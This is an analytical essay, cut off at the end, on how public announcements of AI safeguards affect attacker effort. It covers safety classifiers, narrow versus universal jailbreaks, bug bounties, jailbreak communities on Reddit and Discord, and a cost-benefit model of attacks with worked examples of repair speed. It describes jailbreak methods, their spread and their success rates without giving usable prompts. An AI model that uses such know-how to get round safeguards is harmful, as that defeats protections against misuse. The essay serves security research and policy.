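# How public announcements of AI safeguards affect the effort attackers put into breaking them

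## Safeguards, announcements and the people who respond to them

A safeguard on an AI system is a measure meant to stop people from misusing it. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, need safeguards because a model that can explain chemistry to students can also explain it to someone planning a poisoning. Most of these companies describe their safeguards publicly in launch posts, research papers and system cards (documents released with a new model that describe its tests and risks). An announcement here means any public statement that a safeguard exists, how it works, how well it did in tests or where it fails.

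Customers, regulators and would-be attackers all read the same announcement of a safeguard. Does it make the attackers try harder? If so, is learning about the safeguard's weaknesses worth the damage their attacks do?

### What stands between a request and an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of rules that let a chatbot provide recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

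The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped guide, distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model from those they add around it at deployment. To build in protection before anyone sends a request, a developer can filter the training data so that the model is never trained on certain virology papers, for instance. The next step is refusal training, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train the model to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones.

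The other safeguards act while the cook is using the system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with fairly typical defences. The developer first limits access by checking who its customers are, which makes it hard for a banned user to come back under a new name. Next, a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful, checks the question about mustard and lets it through. The model writes the recipe. Before the cook sees it, a second classifier checks the question and answer together, which catches some cases where an innocent-looking question has drawn out a dangerous answer. Finally, the developer keeps records of blocked requests and looks for repeat offenders, who face a suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report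 to the police.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups the measures differently but describes their purpose as making misuse "difficult or unappealing". A classifier makes misuse difficult even if nobody has heard of it, while the threat of a ban makes misuse unappealing only to people who know about the threat.

Safeguards can still block legitimate users. Classifiers mistakenly block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and developers often prefer one kind of error to the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin.

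### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. If an overcautious classifier blocked a request for a mustard recipe and a cook reworded it until it went through, that would technically be a jailbreak. Anthropic calls this kind minor because it reaches only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

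Universal jailbreaks worry specialists most because someone seriously trying to cause harm needs many answers from a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who attacks models for the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes getting a model to say something toxic once from having a reusable method for extracting accurate, harmful information. He adds that outsiders get a confused picture because a system card may truthfully report that a model resists jailbreaks on biology questions on the same day that somebody posts a screenshot of it saying something vile on another topic.

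Definitions differ on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Clymer and colleagues set the strictest test, under which an attack must mechanically reword any question and get the same response as unrestricted access would. In one of its contests, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that got answers to eight questions out of ten would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but would fail in Anthropic's contest. Developers often report in launch posts that no universal jailbreak was found, but this means little unless the reader knows which test they used.

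### What an announcement can reveal

Announcements vary in how much they give away. Four things are worth keeping apart:

1. That a safeguard exists. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that classifiers would watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported.
2. How it works. Anthropic's post on Constitutional Classifiers explains that the company writes rules in plain language, has a model generate examples of allowed and forbidden text from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples.
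3. How well it tested. ITPro quoted Anthropic's statement that an outside bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours.
4. Where it fails. After a public challenge in 2025, Anthropic listed the broad families of attack that had worked best.

Real documents mix descriptions of a safeguard's design with details of where its limits are. For example, Anthropic has published a long list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow.

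Attackers can also learn things from a product's behavior that no document contains. When a classifier blocks a request and notifies the user, an attacker learns that the attempt failed and can adjust the next one. Hiding the intervention removes that signal, but it also keeps other users from knowing about it. Fortune (2026) reported that under one Fable 5 restriction, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without notifying users, although the system card disclosed the restriction. Critics objected that a tool should either do what they ask or openly refuse.

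### The audiences

Those critics speak for ordinary users, who want the model to work and to know when its answers are being limited. Most of these users will never try a jailbreak and encounter safeguards mainly through false alarms, which an unfinished safeguard can produce in large numbers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with what it described as a very broad biology classifier and refined it over the following weeks, because refining it before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

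Hobbyist jailbreakers want to break a model's safeguards and be recognised for it. Blue41, a site hosted by the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes the pride security researchers take in getting round a model's restrictions and their delight at the press coverage. The best-known hobbyist goes by Pliny the Liberator, and according to SecurityWeek he announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. A developer who boasts about a new defence is almost inviting people with these motives to break it.

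Paid researchers do similar work with permission. This is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system for its owner to find its weaknesses. Some are employees or contractors, and others hunt bounties. They want money, credit, a safe place to report and the freedom to publish once the developer has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers seldom get all four. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. The bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for the most dangerous weapons topics require secrecy agreements with no end date, so many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. The same person can switch between paid research and hobby jailbreaking from month to month, depending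 on the terms.

Criminals and terrorists want usable help from AI and gain nothing from publicity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such attackers have good reason to keep a working technique secret, so counts of public jailbreaks will tend to miss the people who matter most.

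Rival firms want to copy both a model's abilities and its safeguards, so they have reason to break the safeguards as well as to learn from them. They can copy the abilities by distillation, which means training their own model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. CMOtech UK lists large-scale distillation among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers screen for. FAR.AI drew up a minimum standard for safeguards entirely from defences that developers already run, and notes that the methods have been described publicly. A competitor with weak safeguards could read those descriptions and catch up.

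Governments want to know whether a model is safe enough to sell and when they should step in. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for deciding when to act on a jailbreak. The US government still put export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its launch, because of a reported bypass.

### Measuring effort and maturity

Attacker effort is the number of people trying to break a safeguard multiplied by the average time or money each person spends, or the average number of prompts each person sends. For example, if N people spend an average of h hours each, the effort is N × h hours. A developer could estimate much of this from its own logs.

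Total hours are safer to compare across cases than the number of participants, which varies more with who is counted. For its 2025 challenge, Anthropic counted 339 people and about 3,700 hours when it included only those who had passed at least one question, and 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours when it included everybody. The second count has about forty times as many people but not quite three times as many hours, because the additional participants spent roughly half an hour each.

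The effort attackers spend on breaking a safeguard is easily confused with the effort required to break it. Clymer and colleagues measure the effort required. Each member of a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer then plots the number answered against the hours spent, and a better safeguard produces a flatter curve.

A safeguard is mature when people have attacked it, and the developer has repaired it, until new breaks are rare and hard to find. Effort per new break is a better measure of maturity than the number of breaks, because a safeguard that nobody bothers to attack also shows few breaks. There are at least two ways to estimate that effort.

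The simplest way to measure a safeguard's maturity is to time an expert breaking it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system's defences against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the newer one's. Part of that gap arose because a publicly known attack still worked on the older system, while the expert had to devise a new one for the newer system. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so maturity is a matter of degree. It also varies by topic within a single model. Davies gives times of about five hours for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful topics on the same system, so it makes little sense to call a whole model mature.

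In July 2026, FAR.AI ran an automated attack kit against four models and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. The kit never found one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put their cost at above $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses that kit. Five days after FAR.AI published them, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (who runs FAR.AI) pointed to a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

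### Two answers

One argument is that publicity brings attacks forward. Capable people learn from an announcement that there is something new to beat, and they learn it on launch day, when the developer has had the least chance to learn from real attacks. Publishing details makes matters worse. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for more open system cards, concedes that too much disclosure may give attackers a roadmap. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attackers who prepare doctored inputs on a stand-in model before using them on the real target. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when the stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. If the same holds for chatbots, which the study did not test, just knowing that a defence exists would help an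 attacker.

The other answer is that publicity leads people to find and repair weak defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can train a model against an attack only once they have examples of it. If a safeguard is unannounced, developers receive few examples from people inclined to report them. *Blueprints of Trust* cites the history of open-source software as a precedent. It says that openness led people to find more flaws and fix them sooner, which made the software more secure, although critics had expected published code to help attackers.

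Both sides can agree that announcements attract attacks and that nobody should publish a working jailbreak before there is a fix. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more disclosure, say this. The two sides disagree about whether the people who report jailbreaks or the people who exploit them will find them first, how quickly a repair follows, and how long it lasts. Evidence from software repairs may not apply here, since Anthropic says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, a developer that announces early faces attacks at once and benefits much later, but if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, the exposed period could be short enough to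 accept.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute cautiously welcomed public programmes for finding jailbreaks, provided that developers deal with known weaknesses before opening one. They listed how public such programmes should be among the questions for further research.

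## A model of how much attackers try

Whether publicity does more harm than good depends partly on how many people decide that an attack is worth the effort. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) represented that decision for software flaws with a small model of an attacker's profits. They then examined attack records from decoy computers.

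### From one attacker's profit to the number of attacks

An attacker in the model needs a working exploit, which is a tool or method that takes advantage of the flaw. Writing or buying one costs a fixed amount, C₀. Each attempt then costs a further c, succeeds with probability p, and brings a gain of ρ if it succeeds. In the paper, p is the chance that a randomly chosen computer has the flaw and that its owner has not installed the fix. Somebody who makes k attempts can expect a profit of

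ρkp − ck − C₀ = k(ρp − c) − C₀

Each extra attempt adds the same amount, ρp − c. If that amount is negative, no number of attempts will pay. If it is positive, the attacker should make as many attempts as possible, up to a limit of κ. The attack is therefore worth starting only if

κ(ρp − c) > C₀

Fixed costs differ between people, since a few attackers are skilled programmers and many others can only run tools that somebody else wrote. Let F(x) be the share of attackers whose fixed cost is below x. If there are N potential attackers and a share m of them know about the flaw, then

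total attacks = N · m · κ · F(κ(ρp − c))

The formula in the published paper differs slightly from the one given here. It has ρ outside the inner bracket, where it multiplies the cost c as well as the probability p, and the sentence before it leaves ρ out of F. These two versions follow from the profit function only if one success is worth exactly one unit of money, in which case all three versions agree.

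Later work on AI security uses much the same condition. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), attackers go ahead only if the value of the target times the chance of success exceeds their cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that when the fixed cost is high, attackers have to use an exploit very widely to make it profitable. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says the defender's aim is to raise the cost of an attack well above what the attacker would gain. At the time, jailbreaking most models was so cheap that real attackers seldom used expensive methods.

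### Carrying the model over to AI safeguards

Applying Arora and colleagues' formula to AI safeguards extends their work, which was not about AI, so the terms need new definitions. N is everybody who might try to break a model's safeguards, and m is the share of them who know there is something to break. The exploit is a jailbreak, C₀ is the time and money it takes to devise or find one, and p is the chance that an attempt with it gets a harmful answer. The limit κ is the number of attempts a person can make before running out of patience or losing the account.

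Some of these quantities can be measured. The 10 minutes and 7 hours that the UK AI Security Institute recorded for its experts are estimates of C₀ for two systems. C₀ also varies a great deal between people attacking the same system. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks, as reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's rankings. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 for random combinations and 231 for those chosen by experts. An expert would therefore expect to need much less effort than a beginner to find a working method, and F describes how C₀ varies between attackers.

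The four kinds of announcement should then act on different parts of the formula. These are the likely directions:

| What the developer announces | Share aware (m) | Share for whom an attack pays (F) | Chance per attempt (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Rises | Changes little | Changes little |
| How it works | Rises, mostly among specialists | Rises, because a method costs less to devise | May rise |
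| How well it tested | Rises | Falls, if attackers believe the result | The expected chance falls but the real one stays the same |
| Where it fails | Rises | Rises until the developer repairs the weakness | Rises until the repair, then falls |

Attackers decide whether to start based on the p they expect, which test results can change, but the number of successes depends on the real p. Exaggerated results may therefore scare people off for a while without making the model any harder to break. If a developer publishes nothing, attackers may expect the model to be easier to break than it is.

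### How much deterrence cancels out the attention

In an invented example, there are 10,000 potential attackers, each able to make 50 attempts. Before any announcement, 5% of them know about the safeguard, and attacking is worthwhile for 10% of those who know. So 500 people know about the safeguard, and 50 of them attack, making 2,500 attempts in total.

Now the developer announces the safeguard and awareness rises to 20%. If nothing else changes, 200 people attack and make 10,000 attempts. To bring the total back to 2,500, F would have to fall from 10% to 2.5%. The model multiplies awareness by willingness, so an announcement that makes four times as many people aware has to deter three quarters of those who would otherwise have attacked to keep the total the same.

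How discouraging the announcement would need to be depends on the spread of fixed costs. Suppose they are spread evenly between $0 and $5,000, each success is worth $600, and each attempt costs $2. If attackers expect 2% of attempts to succeed, one attempt earns $12 on average, so 50 attempts bring a net gain of $500 before the fixed cost. An attack is profitable for anybody whose fixed cost is below $500, which is 10% of people. To reduce that share to 2.5%, the net gain from 50 attempts has to drop to $125, which means the expected success rate has to fall to 0.75%. The announcement would have to convince attackers that their chances were little more than a third of what they had thought. Below about 0.33%, an attempt earns less than the $2 it costs, and even somebody with a free jailbreak should give up.

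A better defence can only reduce the number of attempts in this model, because each attacker makes either κ attempts or none, which is too simple if attackers can choose how hard to try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a race in which the attacker and the defender's own testers look for the same weakness. The attacker sees the defences before deciding how much effort to put in, much as it would after an announcement. As the testers get faster, the attacker at first searches harder to keep up. If the speed of repair stays fixed, by the paper's formula the attacker's effort peaks when the testers work at a quarter of the rate that would make the attacker quit, and the attacker still wins half of the races at that point. Effort then declines, and it reaches zero once the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of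 repair is high enough.

The attacker's chance of winning falls throughout, even while effort is rising. A burst of attacks after an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the announcement made the system less safe, since attackers may just need to work harder than before.

### Adding time

So far the model has covered the number of attempts at a single point in time, but attacks also give the developer examples to use in repairs. Suppose two safeguards both start out stopping 98% of attempts. The quiet one faces 100 attempts a day, and the attackers' success rate stays at 2%. The announced one faces 400 attempts a day, but the developer learns from them, and its repairs halve the success rate every 20 days.

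The quiet safeguard loses 2 attempts a day, so its total after t days is 2t. The announced one starts by losing 8 a day. Adding up its shrinking daily losses gives a total of about

231 × (1 − 2^(−t/20))

which can never exceed 231. On day 40 the announced safeguard's success rate is down to 0.5%, and both safeguards lose 2 attempts a day. By then attackers have broken the announced one about 173 times and the quiet one 80 times, so it still has a lot of ground to make up. At day 100 the totals are 224 and 200. They draw level near day 113, and at day 200 the announced safeguard has 231 successes against it while the quiet one has 400.

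Changing only the speed of repair gives these totals:

| Safeguard | Successes by day 100 | Successes by day 200 | Level with the quiet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, never repaired | 200 | 400 | – |
| Announced, rate halves every 10 days | 115 | 115 | Day 57 |
| Announced, rate halves every 20 days | 224 | 231 | Day 113 |
| Announced, rate halves every 40 days | 380 | 447 | Day 226 |

However quickly the success rate halves, the total number of successful attempts against the announced safeguard equals the total against the unannounced one after about 5.7 halvings. Someone judging the policy at day 100 should therefore prefer the announcement only if repairs halve the success rate in less than about 18 days. At day 200, the limit is about 35 days. The break-even day also depends on how much the announcement increases attempts. If the success rate halves every 20 days, the totals meet on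 day 46 when the announcement doubles attempts and on day 231 when it multiplies them by eight.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a similar reversal in the balance between attack and defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe found in 2019. Extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Early effort favours the attacker because the defender has to work through every flaw, while the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed.

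The example's assumption that the quiet developer never repairs anything favors announcements. A real developer would see some attacks in its logs and could make repairs. If those repairs halved the success rate every 60 days, attackers would succeed at most about 173 times against the quiet safeguard, and their total against the announced one would always be higher. Over a long enough period, an announcement that quadruples the attacks reduces the number of successes only if it also makes repairs more than four times as fast.

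In another respect, the example is harsh on the announced safeguard, because it assumes 400 attempts a day however rarely they succeed, although the profit condition implies that attackers will drop out. With the dollar figures above, if every attacker had to pay for a new method after each repair, the announced safeguard's total would stop at about 96 successes, and the quiet safeguard's total would pass it around day 48. If attackers could keep using a method they had already paid for, they would continue until an attempt no longer covered its $2 cost, around day 52. The announced safeguard's total would then stop at about 192, and the quiet safeguard's total would pass it around day 96.

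The second pattern looks closer to how people attack software. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that mass attackers put off paying for a new exploit until the old one stops being profitable. They checked this against attacks that security software recorded on more than a million computers. For about 800 days after the first attack on a computer, a second attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one.

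### What decides the speed of repair

Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that software owners may take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. At that pace, the number of unpatched systems halves roughly every 55 days. An announced safeguard repaired at the same pace would need about 310 days to draw level in the example above.

A company that runs its own AI model can do better, since one change to a classifier protects every user. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks caught by its classifiers, posted online or submitted by bounty hunters. But frequent updates do not guarantee a short halving time, because if each one blocks only a single prompt, attackers can reword the prompt and carry on.

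Majumdar and Chavan calculate how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 working attacks, in 10 families of 10, and a tester finds one of the 100 at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack the tester found, their formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to block all 100. If each repair blocks the whole family, the average is about 29. Google in effect disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about which of these numbers is closer to the truth.

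Repairs also have to last. Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee that a defender will eventually close every attack on a finite list holds only if each remaining attack always has some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. Real updates can violate the last condition. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the four other areas they tested. A developer that replaces its model every few months may never reach the point where an early announcement benefits it, unless its repairs carry over to the next version.

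Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer cannot patch a weakness after release. The success rate against a released copy therefore never halves, and extra attention only increases the number of attacks. The developer can still use what it learns in its next model.

### What the model leaves out

Every success counts the same in these examples, whether someone got a chatbot to produce an insult or to help with a pathogen. This probably makes announcements look worse than they are, because many of the people drawn in by publicity may be hobbyists. If each success by a newcomer did a tenth as much harm as one by an original attacker, the totals in the main example would become equal around day 16 instead of day 113. But one success by a sufficiently dangerous attacker could do more harm than all the others combined.

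Harm may also come some time after a jailbreak. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats a model's safeguards, but the risk takes about three months to exceed the developer's limit, because a novice needs weeks or months of help to do large-scale damage. A developer that reacts within a month would be in time. These figures depend on example settings, and Clymer and colleagues warn that their approach does not suit harms that need only a few answers from the model. For other harms, counting successful jailbreaks overstates the danger of a burst that follows a launch and is quickly fixed.

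Attacks that the defender never sees weaken the case for announcing, because developers can only repair breaks that somebody notices. Suppose that a quarter of the initial successes against the announced safeguard use methods the developer never discovers. Repairs then push the success rate down towards 0.5% instead of zero. With 400 attempts a day, that is still 2 successes a day, the same as for the quiet safeguard, so the early losses are never made up. The result in the main example depends heavily on the developer finding nearly all the methods that work.

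When one attacker posts a jailbreak, the fixed cost for everybody else can fall to almost nothing. Arora and colleagues let the cost of an exploit fall over time, but their model does not connect that fall to any particular attacker's success. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own tools and mostly take them from a shared pool. In the first example, if a free method made an attack worthwhile for everybody who knew about the safeguard, the 500 people aware before the announcement would make 25,000 attempts instead of 2,500. With awareness at 20%, there would be 100,000 attempts. Sharing therefore increases attempts tenfold, compared with fourfold for the announcement. However, the developer can also see a publicly posted method and fix the weakness it exploits.

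The formula covers people who attack for status only if ρ includes applause, in which case ρ depends on the announcement. *The Economics of Computer Hacking* (Leeson and Coyne, 2005) assumes that some hackers work for fame and hack more when more of it is on offer. Admirers can supply fame with almost no effort. The evidence on motives is mixed. Leeson and Coyne cite a survey of over 200 hackers at two conventions in 2000 in which nobody gave fame as a reason for hacking, although security experts and other hackers often rank it near the top.

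A boast about strong test results could deter people who attack for money without deterring those who attack for status. In the dollar example, lowering the expected success rate from 2% to 0.75% drove away three quarters of those who would have attacked for money. If the boast also raised the value of being the first to break the safeguard from $600 to $1,600, an attempt would still be worth $12 on average, and someone who attacks for status would be as willing to try as before.

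## How announcements draw attackers from jailbreak communities

People who jailbreak chatbots for fun mostly do it with others. They borrow each other's prompts, test them together and post the results, so one person who reads an announcement can alert thousands of others. The profit model does not account for this because it treats each attacker as deciding alone.

### Where people gather and how prompts spread

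For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the most active posters and asked each one whom else to talk to. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Attackers gathered on Twitter, Reddit, and various Discord and Slack channels, and one interviewee thought the active core on Twitter was a dozen people at most.

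Members of these communities were careful about credit. One interviewee who had compiled a collection of examples insisted that most were other people's work. Companies' own red teams also used the public posts. One team had used an academic framework to attack its first systems, but started over for language models by copying what Twitter users were doing.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mainly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. Of those accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once. Only 28 kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to new models.

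Those 28 would probably have noticed a new safeguard without any publicity. The people an announcement attracts are more likely to resemble the 632, who tried once and stopped. That would raise the number of attackers by a lot but the total hours they spend by much less.

Most jailbreaks also disappeared quickly. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording, more than 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. This is probably because people copy and adapt prompts that work and forget those that don't.

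Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly. A developer who watched only Reddit would have learned of it nearly five months late.

When Shen and colleagues tried the prompts on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of them worked less than 10% of the time. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. But modest rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to as much as 86%. The safeguard seems to have blocked individual attacks but not close variants of them, like the slow kind of repair in Majumdar and Chavan's calculation.

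### Growth and a crackdown

By late 2023, the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it had more than 229,000, about seventeen times as many, when Reddit banned it in December 2025. But membership is a poor measure of effort. In the 2023 data, only 183 accounts had shared a jailbreak there, equal to about 1.4% of the membership.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the much larger general forum, r/ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. The share of posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% in March 2023 to 0.4% at the end of that period. This doesn't show that fewer people were jailbreaking, since some of them may have moved to the dedicated forum or stopped finding it worth a post. Turnover was high here as well, with 89,346 users writing an average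 of about 1.5 posts each.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) concludes that the people who remain aren't getting better at jailbreaking. In real conversations, jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, while the models' answers became less toxic over time. If so, hobbyists respond to a stronger safeguard by making more attempts or giving up, and seldom by inventing a cleverer attack. Shen and colleagues had found that jailbreak prompts grew longer during 2023, but longer prompts aren't necessarily more complex.

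Old prompts may also be less useful on new models than they used to be. In 2023, the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded more than 90% of the time on four other models. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested 198 weaknesses, collected from online communities between January and May 2025, on nine commercial models and found that they carried over between models only to a limited extent. A community therefore has more work to do each time a company launches a model, whatever the company says about its safeguards.

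In its notice, Reddit said r/ChatGPTJailbreak had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site. Users said there had been no warning. At about the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and users who break the rule may lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced Reddit users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms.

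Bans like these make it harder for casual newcomers to find a working prompt, so they need more effort to start an attack. The bans also push regular members towards places where developers see less of what they do. A developer who relies on public posts to find weaknesses could end up facing fewer attackers but fixing weaknesses more slowly.

### What a claim of strength does to each motive

Most of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described starting with a question about whether a model would do something and getting "trapped for an hour or two". Announcing an unusually strong safeguard raises the same kind of question, so it should attract more curious people. They probably won't keep trying for long, and many may give up if the safeguard survives the first weekend. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees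 estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it.

Boasting about a safeguard makes being the first to break it more valuable to people who want status, so their effort should jump after the announcement and drop once somebody publicly claims a break, as Pliny the Liberator did with Fable 5. But people can also gain status without jailbreaks. The interviewee who mentioned reaching 100,000 people did so by getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

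The most direct evidence that claims of safety can provoke attacks comes from an interviewee who was worried about AI. He didn't want OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, or anyone else to believe that the company had powerful AI under control, and he wanted people to see how quickly safeguards fail against a clever opponent. A more emphatic claim of safety would give someone like him more reason to attack. But he is only one person, and he was speaking in the first months of ChatGPT, when safeguards were much easier to break. Someone had also once complained to him that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a craze.

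Hobbyists often draw researchers to the subject. In the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers commonly said they began studying red-teaming after seeing users get round safeguards and share the conversations online. Others had entered competitions or needed to check models against the European Union's AI Act. Announcing that a safeguard is strong should increase research effort, because breaking a respected defence makes a better paper than breaking a weak one. This effect could arrive months after the launch and outlast the hobbyists' interest.

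A prize can attract paid participants to a hard target, but people who just want cheap access to a model's help have reason to look elsewhere if they believe the claim that its safeguards are strong. People who want to cause harm have the same reason. Sellers of jailbroken access may gain from a strong safeguard because it makes such access scarcer. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reported in August 2026 that a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

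If these guesses are right, announcing that a safeguard is strong mostly encourages people who publish their results and mostly discourages people who keep them secret. The number of public jailbreaks could then rise after an announcement even if the most dangerous attackers are trying less.

### Do refusals provoke people?

The effect of an announcement on resentment is harder to predict. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to push back when somebody seems to be taking away a freedom. A user who sees a refusal as censorship might try to get round it on principle, even if the original request hardly mattered. An announcement could add to this resentment by making the restriction look deliberate, or reduce it by giving a good reason for the restriction.

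In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how 480 people reacted to safety refusals. Each participant rated a chatbot's replies to eight requests, imagining an innocent motive for half of them and a malicious motive for the rest. Participants preferred a full answer regardless of the motive. The next best reply gave general information without usable detail, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

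That vague reply did not indicate to the user that the chatbot was withholding anything. Critics of Fable 5 objected to much the same practice once they knew about it, so ratings from an experiment in which nobody learns of the withholding may be too favourable.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 599 people rated a series of 18 replies from a system that never, seldom or often refused to answer. The system refused because information was missing or conflicting, not for safety reasons. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent.

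An explained refusal is a small announcement, since it tells the user that a limit exists and why. These results are therefore weak evidence that people mind being blocked more than they mind being told about the limit. They also suggest that if an unfinished safeguard blocks many harmless requests, better explanations can't make up for it.

*Polite But Boring?* (2026) comes closer to the psychological theory, because it measures reactance itself. But its chatbot gives advice rather than refusing requests, for example when someone with dietary recommendations chooses a salty meal.

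None of these experiments measured whether people reworded a blocked request or went looking for a jailbreak. Posts on r/ChatGPT hint that annoyed users often don't look for jailbreaks. Complaints about censorship and content rules made up 5.9% of posts in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025, while the share about jailbreak techniques fell to about a tenth of its peak. However, the people complaining could have been using jailbreaks they found elsewhere.

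A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people a harmless task that a safeguard blocks, tell a random half that the safeguard is very hard to beat, and count how many times each person tries again.

### The Sora 2 watermark

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), which the company published the same day, said that every video would carry hidden information about its origin and, at launch, a visible watermark. It also said that OpenAI's own search tools could trace videos back to Sora.

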